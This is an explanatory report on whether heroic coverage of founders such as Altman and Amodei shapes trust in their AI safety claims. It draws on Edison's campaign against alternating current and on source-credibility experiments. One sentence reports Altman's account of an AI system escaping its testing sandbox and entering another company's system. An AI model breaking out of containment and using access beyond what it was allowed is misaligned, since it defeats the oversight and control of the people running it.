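# How heroic founder narratives shape public trust in claims about AI safety

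## What a heroic founder narrative is, and what it might do to trust

A heroic founder narrative is an account of a technology company that attributes its achievements to the vision, courage or genius of one person. Journalists, biographers and the companies themselves produce such accounts. Historians of technology have long objected that these accounts leave out nearly everyone who did the work. The accounts may also affect what people believe about safety, though this has drawn less attention. When a company with a famous founder says its product is safe or dangerous, hardly anyone outside the company can check the claim, and people may believe it partly because of the founder's reputation.

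On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay containing a claim of each kind. Amodei (2026) wrote "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. He also called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and urged the industry to slow down. Anthropic was delaying the pretraining (the long first phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend).

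A member of the public can't inspect that security or tell whether six weeks is long enough to fix it, but can form a view of Amodei from the biographical details in the essay. It opens with Amodei's start as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected the Amodei family, then describes the move into AI in 2014 and early work on its risks. All of this may be accurate, and some of it is relevant to whether Amodei knows the subject, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether the risks are small.

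A listener can believe a founder's warning and reject the same founder's assurance. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) agreed that the danger was extreme but dismissed the remedy. Anthropic had promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on making later models more capable. Häggström compared this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

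### Hero framing, and the claims it surrounds

*Hero framing* is coverage that explains a company's achievements by the vision, courage or genius of one person. MIT Technology Review's *Tech's Enduring Great-Man Myth* (2015) traces the idea behind it to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Carlyle, who argued in 1840 that world history is essentially the history of great men. The magazine's main modern example was Elon Musk. According to the biographer Ashlee Vance, engineers at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, were furious whenever he told reporters that he had more or less designed the Falcon rocket himself. Tesla, his electric car company, relied on lithium-ion batteries that federal agencies had helped to pay for, and on a $465 million loan agreement with the Department of Energy. A heroic profile can be accurate about its hero and still mislead readers about causes. This matters particularly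 for the safety of a rocket or an AI model, which depends heavily on the engineers, testers and regulators whom the profile omits.

A person can be famous, or named in a headline, without being framed as a hero. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own call for limits on AI, *People must remain in control of the future*, under three bylines: its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and the company. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the proposal to the firm. Landymore's headline attributed it to Altman alone, but the article was mocking, so it personalised the news without making anyone a hero. Admiration is easier to see in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an interview in a series called *Titans and Disruptors of Industry*.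 A headline about a leader's burden encourages readers to see safety as a matter of one person's conscience. Management scholars study the fame that results from such coverage as *CEO celebrity*, which arises when journalists broadcast that a firm's chief executive caused its success.

In this report, a *founder* is a person who started a company or whom the public credits with starting it. People sometimes dispute who counts as a founder. Martin Eberhard co-founded Tesla and was its first chief executive, but the press often tells the company's story as Elon Musk's alone.

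Four founders matter most in AI. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders made it a nonprofit because they considered that the most trustworthy form for building highly capable AI. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, started xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, now a listed company, on the theory that a careful developer could pull its competitors towards safer practice. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he became DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu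 took over the laboratory's daily operations.

These people and their firms make two sorts of claim about safety. A *safety assurance* is a company's claim that its product or conduct is safe enough, such as Altman's statement to Fortune that "we will not put the world in harm's way". A *risk warning* is a claim by a company or founder that a technology, including their own, is dangerous. Either sort can take several forms, and outsiders have very different chances of checking them:

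- **Test results.** Altman told Fortune about an AI system that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing it, and got into another company's system. The other company can at least confirm its side of such an event.
- **Release decisions**, including decisions to delay training. Outsiders may see that a model is late. They can't easily see why.
- **Commitments.** Anthropic's 14-day wait is specific enough for an inspector with access to verify. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and as Constantin pointed out, their proposal doesn't say who would check that laboratories follow the rules.
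- **Forecasts of danger.** Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported two: people lose control of AI, or one person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power. Nobody can verify a forecast like that in time to be of use.

An *outside check* is evidence on a safety claim that the company does not control, such as an inspection, published data or an independent test. Without one, a listener relies mostly on *source credibility*, meaning how believable an audience finds a speaker. It has two parts, perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness, and a founder can score well on one and badly on the other. An audience may suspect that a speaker's background keeps them from knowing the truth (*knowledge bias*), or that the speaker knows the truth and has reasons not to tell it (*reporting bias*). Founders of AI companies presumably face more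 suspicion of reporting bias. Even a warning can look profitable. For example, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. Hero framing could ease both suspicions by presenting the founder as brilliant and selfless. It could also work through the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one trait raises the rating of unrelated traits.

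### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people trust a founder is a separate question from whether they should, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person trusted. Ideally the two go together, but in practice people trust frauds and ignore honest engineers. A society that disbelieves a true warning makes as real a mistake as one that believes a false assurance.

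In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill finds it puzzling that so much work on trust, including polling, studies people's attitudes without assessing whether the objects of those attitudes deserve them. Such findings are useful to anyone who wants to influence the public, but of little help to someone deciding whom to believe.

Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman* reports that at a 2023 Bloomberg conference in San Francisco, the OpenAI chief argued that people should not trust him and that control of powerful AI should spread to everyone. If some of the audience found this candid and trusted Altman more afterwards, their trust would have grown without any change in OpenAI's testing, security or governance.

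### Three links from coverage to policy

The suggestion that hero framing makes people readier to accept safety claims packs three causal statements together:

1. Coverage shapes the founder's image, so that people who read heroic accounts rate the founder as more expert or more honest.
2. The image shapes belief, so that people who think better of the founder are more likely to accept what the founder says about safety.
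3. Belief shapes action. People who accept the claim then support different laws, vote differently, or use the product more or less freely.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. Readers might admire Musk's rockets and shrug at Musk's views on AI.

Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, recommend testing a sequence like this with a separate experiment on each link wherever researchers can both measure and manipulate the middle variable. Their model is a pair of 1974 studies of self-fulfilling stereotypes. In the first, White participants interviewed Black and White applicants, who were working with the researchers, and behaved more distantly towards the Black ones. In the second, trained interviewers treated White applicants in either the distant or the warmer manner, and those treated distantly performed worse. Because each experiment assigned its cause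 at random, together they made a strong case that applicants' race affected their performance through the interviewers' manner.

The same approach would work for founders. To test whether coverage shapes a founder's image, a researcher would randomly assign readers to either a heroic profile or a plain account of the same company, with the same facts about its products, and ask them to rate the founder. To test whether that image affects belief, the researcher would keep the safety claim word for word the same and vary what participants knew about the speaker. This experiment needs both an assurance and a warning, since people may respond to them differently. Finally, to test whether belief affects support or behavior, the researcher would change whether people believe the claim and measure their support for a law or, better, something they actually do.

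The quality measured in one experiment has to be the same one manipulated in the next, according to Spencer and colleagues. If heroic profiles raise a founder's rating for brilliance but the follow-up experiment varies honesty, the two experiments don't establish a causal chain. Spencer and colleagues are also wary of a common shortcut, in which researchers measure the proposed middle step and the outcome in a single experiment and use statistics to connect them, because the connection between those two measurements is essentially correlational. For example, a reader who already loves ChatGPT may rate Altman highly and believe his assurances without the rating having caused the belief.

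Heroic coverage may have only a small effect on policy support. Suppose, for illustration, that it improves the founder's image by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and that each of the two later steps passes on three-tenths of the effect. Policy support would then change by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary survey experiment to detect. This calculation assumes that everyone responds alike. The effect would be larger if the people most impressed by profiles were also the most inclined to defer to founders.

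Most existing studies of AI don't test these links directly. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,491 people in the United States on whether news about AI affects trust in AI, with no founder involved. In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe an experiment from late 2021 in which they randomly assigned all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to receive different emails about AI. Emails built around a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, raised engagement by 30% over emails with only basic information about the organisation that sent them. Expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for an online seminar, so the experiment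 shows that stories get legislators' attention, but not whether stories change their beliefs or votes. The stories also weren't about founders.

Trust in AI companies and perceived risk from AI are associated with opposite views on slowing AI development. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. For each standard deviation of additional trust in AI companies, support for slowing AI development was 0.27 standard deviations lower, with demographics, politics, exposure to AI and other kinds of trust held constant. When the researchers added perceived risk to the model, each standard deviation of it was associated with 0.49 more support for slowing down, and the figure for company trust shrank to 0.14. If these relationships were causal, a founder whom the public believed completely would lower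 support for restrictions with each assurance and raise it with each warning. Hero framing could then strengthen belief in both kinds of claim and leave the average view of regulation about the same.

A poll on its own can't establish any of the three links. A finding that, say, a third of Americans trust Altman doesn't compare people who read heroic coverage with similar people who didn't, or show how respondents judge a particular safety claim or what they would do about it. A low figure doesn't rule out an effect either, since trust might have been even lower without the coverage. Polls are more useful when they repeat the same question before and after an event, although other things have usually changed by then too.

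### Other reasons to believe or disbelieve

Trust in a founder's safety claims could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to heroic coverage. Four are serious enough that anyone presenting evidence that such coverage affects trust has to address them.

The most obvious other explanation for a link between flattering founder profiles and trust is experience of the product. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted a technology more when they were confident in its performance and free to choose whether to use it. A chatbot that works well could produce both trusting users and flattering profiles, so the two would rise together even if nobody read the profiles. If this is the explanation, users who can't name the founder should be as trusting as those who can.

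Politics may also affect trust. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how an issue that at first looked bipartisan becomes partisan. As this happens with AI, people may accept or reject what Musk or Amodei says about it according to which party the speaker seems to favour. People who had read the same coverage would then divide by party.

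As an explanation, lobbying applies mainly to lawmakers. A legislator who repeats a founder's safety argument may be impressed by the founder, have heard the argument from the company's lobbyists, or want its campaign money. Praising the founder at a hearing fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of meetings and donations, and ideally some votes where the company spent money supporting one side while its founder publicly supported the other.

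Finally, people's views of AI founders may depend on how they feel about business and institutions in general. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, trust in AI companies and trust in government had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, even though government would be regulating the companies. Many respondents seem to be trusting or distrustful across the board, so a poor rating for an AI founder may mostly reflect a poor opinion of large organisations. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about a bank or an oil company.

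## Edison's warnings against alternating current, 1886–1893

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, then the most famous inventor in the world, warned Americans that George Westinghouse's electric lighting would kill them. Westinghouse, who had invented the railway air brake, ran a company that distributed electricity as alternating current, while Edison's used direct current. Historians call the dispute the war of the currents, and they can follow it closely because many of the private letters survive. What Edison's side claimed and what officials and customers did afterwards are well documented, but there were no opinion polls, so what the public believed in between is mostly guesswork.

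Newspapers had made Edison famous as the "wizard" of Menlo Park, the New Jersey village where he had his laboratory. When he told the press in 1879 that he had perfected the electric light, shares in gas-lighting companies plummeted, according to *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, a 1992 article in Material History Review. Other experimenters worked with Edison on the switches, meters and generators that the lamp needed, but the press focused on him.

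### Why the wires killed people

Direct current flows one way round a circuit, while alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Edison's system supplied direct current at about 110 volts, where voltage is roughly the pressure that drives the current. The power a wire delivers is voltage multiplied by current, while the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same wire delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and wastes a hundredth as much heat. At 110 volts, Edison needed such thick, expensive copper wires that he could not economically serve anyone more than about a mile from a generating station.

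A transformer can change the voltage of alternating current but not of direct current. It has two coils of wire side by side. A changing current in the first coil induces a current in the second, and the number of turns in each coil determines the new voltage. A steady direct current induces nothing. Westinghouse could therefore send electricity along the street at 1,000 volts and reduce it to 50 before it entered a house. His company opened its first commercial station on 30 November 1886, in Buffalo (Hughes, 1958, *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*).

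High-voltage wires already hung over New York. They fed arc lamps, which lit the streets with a bright discharge between carbon rods. The lamps ran in long chains on a single circuit, so forty lamps at 50 volts each needed 2,000 volts. These lines ran among telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm wires, and their insulation was very poor. Harold Brown, a New York electrical engineer, reported in *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post* that the paint dried out within months, other wires rubbed through the cotton, and electricians called the product "undertaker's wire". The letter dates from 5 June 1888, although the Edison archive's catalogue places it a year later.

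Where worn insulation let an arc line leak current into the ground, anyone who touched the wire while standing on damp pavement could complete the circuit with their body. A telegraph wire that fell across an arc line could carry a fatal current several streets away. Brown's letter described a boy named Streiffer, who died instantly that April when he touched a straggling telegraph wire on East Broadway.

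Brown detested alternating current, yet he blamed nearly all the arc-lighting deaths on a "pulsating" current, which surges but keeps flowing in one direction. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes 2004) instead describes the city's arc lines as carrying alternating current. On either account, high voltage on badly maintained wires killed people. Edison himself considered direct current at 2,000 volts dangerous to life.

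### Edison's early suspicions

Edison distrusted alternating current before he had a commercial reason to. Princeton Info's *The Papers of Thomas Edison* quotes the editors of his papers, who found that in 1882, before Westinghouse entered the lighting business, he recommended an alternating generator to an animal welfare advocate as a humane way to kill large animals. The editors concede that his concerns may now look self-serving and that he later pushed them to "incendiary extremes", but they think he was sincere. Time recounts that in late 1886 he wrote to one of his executives that Westinghouse would "kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size, and he had little reason to feign alarm in a private letter.

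By the end of 1887 Edison also had a strong commercial reason to warn against alternating current. After about a year of selling, Westinghouse had 68 stations to Edison's 121. That December Alfred Southwick, a Buffalo dentist on a New York commission looking for a replacement for hanging, pressed Edison for advice. Edison replied on 19 December that he would gladly help to abolish capital punishment, but that if the state insisted on it, the best apparatus was the "alternating machines" that Westinghouse manufactured in Pittsburgh (*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Alfred Porter Southwick*). The slightest contact with their current, he wrote, "produces instantaneous death". Around the same time the Edison Electric Light Company issued *A Warning*, a pamphlet reprinting reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current.

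New York legalised electrocution on 4 June 1888. The sociologist Moran (1990), in *The Strange Origin of the Electric Chair*, considers Edison's advice to the commission pivotal. That may overstate the advice's effect at this stage. According to Hughes, the head of the commission said that neither its members nor the law specified the type of apparatus, and that they left the choice to the superintendent of prisons.

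### Harold Brown's animal experiments

Brown's letter to the newspaper appeared the day after the execution law passed and ended with six proposed rules. Five were sensible engineering for arc lighting, including waterproof insulation and a device to stop the current whenever a wire touched the ground. The sixth would have banned alternating current above 300 volts, making it nearly useless for long-distance transmission.

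To prove his case, Brown turned to Edison, who lent him his laboratory in West Orange, New Jersey, and an assistant, Arthur Kennelly. On 30 July 1888, in a lecture room at Columbia College in New York, Brown repeatedly shocked a caged 76-pound dog with direct current at up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the first shocks had weakened the dog, so a few days later he killed three dogs with alternating current alone. Afterwards, according to Moran, Brown declared that alternating current was fit only for killing stray dogs, livestock and condemned prisoners.

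Brown was right that alternating current does more harm than direct current at the same voltage, partly because it clenches the muscles, so a person who grasps a wire may be unable to let go. In December 1888, with Edison and reporters watching, he killed calves and a horse with alternating current at the West Orange laboratory. But his experiments were a poor guide to the risk from lighting. Westinghouse replied in a paid advertisement, *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post*, that Brown had used large, wet contacts and directed the current through the brain and spinal cord. In an accident, the current usually entered through a hand, where the skin resisted it.

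In his letter, Westinghouse also gave assurances at least as sweeping as Edison's warnings. He wrote that the street current "can never, by any possibility, enter the house". Brown had already pointed out in June that only a thin layer of cotton or silk separated the transformer's two coils, and that lightning or damp could break through it. Westinghouse claimed, too, that alternating current was less dangerous than direct current. But he invited the newspaper to send a disinterested expert to investigate, which could have provided an outside check if the expert had seen more than Westinghouse chose to show.

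Westinghouse accused Brown of being paid by Edison's company. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Times*, Brown denied ever working for Edison and challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which each man would take increasing shocks from the type of current he favored until one gave up, but Westinghouse declined.

On 25 August 1889 the New York Sun printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's office. They showed that an officer of the Edison company had asked Brown to send his literature to legislators in Missouri, and that the company had given Brown $5,000 towards buying Westinghouse generators for the state's electric chair. The Thomson-Houston company, another competitor of Westinghouse, had helped him get the generators. Hughes judges the letters authentic partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of the thief and acknowledged that the Sun had published some of his stolen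 papers.

Edison's own files contain further evidence of his dealings with Brown. On 13 May 1889, Brown thanked Edison for a note that had helped and reported that he had supplied the state with "Westinghouse execution dynamos" (*Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*). Edison evidently read the letter, because he scribbled an instruction to Kennelly in the margin. The following month, Kennelly wrote to Brown "at Mr. Edison's instance" to advise him on arguments for a coming court hearing (*Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Harold P Brown*).

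Edison's role in directing the campaign is less clear. Moran puts him behind the scenes throughout and supposes, without offering evidence, that he must have bribed a journalist for a headline. Hughes gives him a smaller part. By 1888 Edison was mainly a consultant to the lighting companies, and he neither planned nor supervised the animal experiments. When the company's treasurer wanted to use the laboratory for one of them, the treasurer wrote to Kennelly so as not to trouble Edison. A story in which Edison plotted everything leaves out the people around him, as does one in which he invented everything.

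### October 1889

The exposure did not finish Brown as an expert, though it should have. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union telegraph lineman, touched a live wire above a crowded Manhattan street and died, and thousands watched his body smoulder in the tangle of wires. Within days reporters were following Brown as he measured how much current was leaking from the city's wires. Feeks's public death had made Brown's warnings credible again, regardless of who was paying him.

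Mayor Hugh Grant had already failed to persuade the Board of Electrical Control, which regulated the wires, to have all the badly insulated ones removed, according to NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. After Feeks died, Grant ordered the arc lights off, and much of Manhattan was dark on the evening of 14 October. The next day a health inspector who had tested the alternating-current circuits for leaks recommended banning high voltage on the city's wires. The companies won an injunction to protect their lines but lost it in December, and workmen then cut the wires down. A report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, archived on Papers Past, described miles of wire falling and citizens who preferred darkness to the danger.

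*Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review, Lloyd Stephens Bryce* reproduces the telegrams in which Bryce, the magazine's editor, asked Edison on 14 October for an article. Bryce urged him to hurry, because the public would soon have forgotten too much to "give full weight to even your word". He evidently thought Edison's word carried exceptional weight, but only while people remembered the accident. On 16 October, the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported that the president of the Board of Health had come to agree with Edison that the city should limit the strength of currents and inspect them. On 20 October, Edison explained the merits of his own low-voltage system in *Electricity Made Safe*, an interview with the New York World.

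None of this shows that Edison's fame influenced the city. Grant turned off the lights before Edison's article appeared, and the sight of a man burning above a lunchtime crowd would have alarmed officials anyway. The city also chose to bury the wires, which Edison opposed. He wanted limits on voltage, and he argued in the article that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops.

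### What was true in Edison's article

Several of Edison's points in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the November issue, were sound. Insulation does decay, and the insulation on New York's overhead wires was decaying. Companies did choose high voltage to save money on copper and land. By his figures, splitting a forty-lamp arc circuit into four circuits of ten would have cut the voltage from 2,000 to 500 but required far more copper. He admired the city's system for boilers, which limited steam pressure and sent inspectors to check, and sensibly proposed the same kind of outside check for electricity.

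Other parts of Edison's warnings were exaggeration or salesmanship. He wrote that alternating current through any living body "means instantaneous death", although linemen had survived such shocks. He called his own low-voltage current harmless and said the public had been in no danger when crossed wires on his company's underground network melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above.

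The restrictions Edison proposed matched his business interests more closely than they matched the danger. He would have allowed direct current up to 600 or 700 volts, well above the 220-volt maximum on his New York network. He could hardly name a safe voltage for alternating current, and he personally wanted to ban it entirely. A total ban would have covered the 50 volts that Westinghouse supplied inside houses, less than half the voltage of Edison's own supply.

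Edison denied that he was arguing for monopoly. He wrote that his company had bought the patents for a complete alternating system, and that he had objected and kept it off the market. Hughes confirms that he opposed using those rights. This is fairly strong evidence that he believed his warnings, since he was turning down a product he could have sold, but he was also protecting an existing network that the product would have made obsolete. Edison could be sincere, self-interested and partly right, and proof of his sincerity wouldn't show which of his claims were accurate, a difficulty that recurs in the modern argument over AI founders' warnings. Each claim had to be checked separately. When Brown publicly attributed thirty deaths to alternating current, Westinghouse's agents, who had their own interest in the outcome, investigated the cases and accepted only one as possibly caused by it.

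### Testimony, the electric chair and the legislatures

In May 1889 a New York court sentenced William Kemmler to death for murder, and lawyers paid by Westinghouse appealed on the ground that electrocution was cruel. That July, in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Samuel Insull*, Brown passed on a request from the state's Attorney General for Edison to testify that the apparatus could produce a certain and painless death. Newspapers had noted how often the experts contradicted one another, but after Edison testified, many people accepted his word that 1,000 volts would easily kill any man. Nobody had yet been executed this way, and Edison had no medical training. His reputation as an inventor may have led people to trust him on a question of physiology, which would be a halo effect, though accounts of the public mood are weak evidence for it.

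On 6 August 1890 Kemmler received 1,300 volts of alternating current for 17 seconds. Doctors pronounced him dead, then discovered that he was alive, and the operators applied the current again. The New York Herald's *First Electrocution Was a Horror Show*, an eyewitness account published the next day and reprinted by RealClearHistory in 2019, blamed "imperfect machinery", and Moran mentions a belt slipping off a second-hand generator. Even so, Edison's claim that "the slightest contacts" caused "instantaneous death" was plainly wrong.

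In February 1890 Edison took part in committee hearings in Virginia on a bill to restrict alternating current. Opponents told the committee that only two of the fourteen cities and towns in the state with electricity used the Edison system, which made it clear that the bill would help Edison's business. The bill failed, as did a similar attempt in Ohio.

### How Edison's side lost

Customers had been choosing alternating current all along. In his 1888 letter, Westinghouse claimed that his company had received orders for 48,000 lights in October alone, compared with the 44,000 the Edison company had sold in a year. By 1889, according to Hughes, Westinghouse led the incandescent lighting business. Edison lost majority control of his companies in a merger that year, and in 1890 their engineers began work on alternating-current equipment. In 1892 financiers merged the Edison business with Thomson-Houston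 to form General Electric, dropping Edison's name. He heard about the deal the day before it was announced.

In May 1892, Westinghouse underbid General Electric for the contract to light the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The company made no profit, but it showed many people a safe alternating-current system in operation, and it later won a share of the Niagara Falls power project. Direct current remained in use in many city centres for decades, but by 1917 alternating current accounted for more than 95 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States.

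Edison's side lost despite his fame, but that doesn't mean the public disbelieved him. In 1890 the Atlantic Monthly ran an article intended to calm exaggerated fears of electricity, so many people were probably still frightened. Lighting companies and town councils decided the outcome as buyers. They could compare prices and look at stations already running in other towns, so they had much less need than newspaper readers to rely on an inventor's word.

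## Experiments on who gets believed, 1951–1978

New Yorkers reading Edison's warning about electric wires in 1889 had to decide whether to believe him and couldn't test the current themselves. Historians can't tell how much his name influenced them, because nobody printed the same warning under a less famous name for a second group of readers. Psychologists began running such comparisons in the middle of the twentieth century. They attributed the same message to different speakers and measured how much listeners' opinions changed. Their experiments concern only one of the three links from coverage to policy, the effect of a speaker's image on belief in what the speaker says.

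### Oppenheimer and Pravda

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland studied films that the US Army showed its soldiers. Soldiers who thought a film was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was informative, but they may have been suspicious people whom no film would have persuaded. To rule this out, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, controlled which source each reader saw.

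Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on current questions: whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article came in two versions, which used much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, and either version could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had said the same of Pravda.

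The students answered questions on the four topics before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Attendance was optional, and only 61 of the 223 students who supplied some data came to all three sessions. Each of the 61 had read four articles, so the main analysis covers 244 readings. The researchers calculated the share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted the share who moved away from it.

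| Topic | Net change, trusted source | Net change, distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All topics | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The overall gap between trusted and distrusted sources is 16.4 percentage points. The significance level that Hovland and Weiss reported implies that the true gap could have been as small as about 4 points or as large as about 29. On the topic of cinemas, the distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than the trusted Fortune magazine.

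The question about atomic submarines produced the biggest gap. It also most resembles a claim about AI safety, since a history student had no way of checking the answer. In some booklets, Oppenheimer concluded that such a submarine was practicable, and in others that it wasn't. The United States launched one in 1954, so his name had made a wrong answer more believable as well as a right one.

The students were more likely to accept a conclusion from a source they trusted, but trust had no visible effect on how much they learned. They answered 84.0% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one. Their existing opinions affected acceptance about as much as the source did. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its conclusion was justified when they trusted the author and 51.2% when they distrusted the author.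 Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%.

Every article carried either a trusted or a distrusted name, so nobody can tell whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or Pravda's reduced it. Hovland and Weiss thought the distrusted names reduced belief more than the trusted names increased it, and wanted later researchers to include a neutral source. If they were right, heroic coverage would increase belief most in the claims of founders people distrust, and fairly little in the claims of founders they already respect. Most AI founders are presumably trusted less than Oppenheimer and more than Pravda.

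### Four weeks later

By the third session the gap had disappeared. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, to 12.3%, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points, to 14.0%. Psychologists call this delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss attributed it to students remembering some of the argument but no longer connecting it with the person who had made it. The students hadn't changed their minds about who was trustworthy, but among those who hadn't initially shared a distrusted source's view, the share who could name the source fell from 93.4% straight after reading to 55.3% a month later.

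Other researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect, and a 1973 review advised them to stop trying. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the results of the available experiments in a meta-analysis and distinguished two patterns. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between the trusted and distrusted sources narrows mainly because the trusted source's message loses influence faster. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who heard the distrusted source become more persuaded than they were at first, by more than any drift among people who heard no message. This stronger pattern needs particular conditions, with persuasion rising more when the arguments were strong, when listeners were able and willing to think about them, and when they learned that the source was unreliable only after hearing the message.

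Newspapers sometimes create those conditions. A reader may find a company's safety argument convincing, learn in the last paragraph how much money the company has riding on it, and a month later remember only the argument. Any advantage a founder gets from heroic coverage ought to fade in the same way. But Hovland and Weiss didn't expect a sleeper effect when people associate a speaker with a position so closely that thinking of one brings the other to mind. In a 1953 experiment, Hovland and Herbert Kelman reminded listeners who had made the argument, and the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers returned. Reporters on AI name the founders almost daily, so the fading that Hovland and Weiss measured may be a poor guide to what happens outside a classroom.

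Trusted speakers can benefit from a delay too. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, found that weak arguments from a credible speaker could grow more persuasive over time if people had focused on the speaker instead of the arguments. A magazine profile directs attention similarly, with pages about the founder's character and a paragraph or two about testing. Readers might later remember that an impressive founder was confident about safety and forget how little the founder had said to support it. This application is an inference, as the researchers didn't study profiles.

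### Listeners for whom the speaker matters most

Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviewed five decades of this research and concluded that more credible sources are generally more persuasive, although credibility is a liability under some conditions.

In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) reported two experiments in which high credibility helped the speaker, hindered the speaker or made no difference, and listeners' prior opinions were an important part of the reason. They proposed that people who disagree with a message tend to argue back silently, and that an authoritative speaker discourages this. People who already agree may leave the case to an authority, whereas a less credible speaker prompts them to think up supporting reasons, which strengthen their opinion. On this account, a revered founder's warning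 might do little to strengthen the opinion of someone who already fears AI.

How much a listener has at stake also matters. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable communicator that contained either two arguments or six. Students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when the communicator was likable. A legislator drafting a bill on AI is somewhat like the students who expected to discuss the topic, while a commuter scrolling past an interview with Sam Altman is more like the others.

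People can have a lot at stake and still be unable to judge the arguments. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) combined 54 sets of data from 18 reports, all of which measured attitudes at least twice after the message, to test whether people rely more on the speaker when they know or care little about a subject. People did so only when they had no existing attitude to the subject and couldn't form one from the message. The studies without existing attitudes used topics such as a made-up product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. Even then, the influence of credibility shrank quickly, over a delay that averaged about two weeks.

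Claims about AI differ in how well they fit this description. Many people have opinions about AI in general, from using it or worrying about their jobs, and a founder's reputation will have to compete with those opinions. Very few have an opinion about whether Anthropic's model weights are secure, or could form one by reading the company's account. Heroic coverage can probably influence belief most when the claim is a narrow technical assurance like this one.

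### Speaking for and against one's own interest

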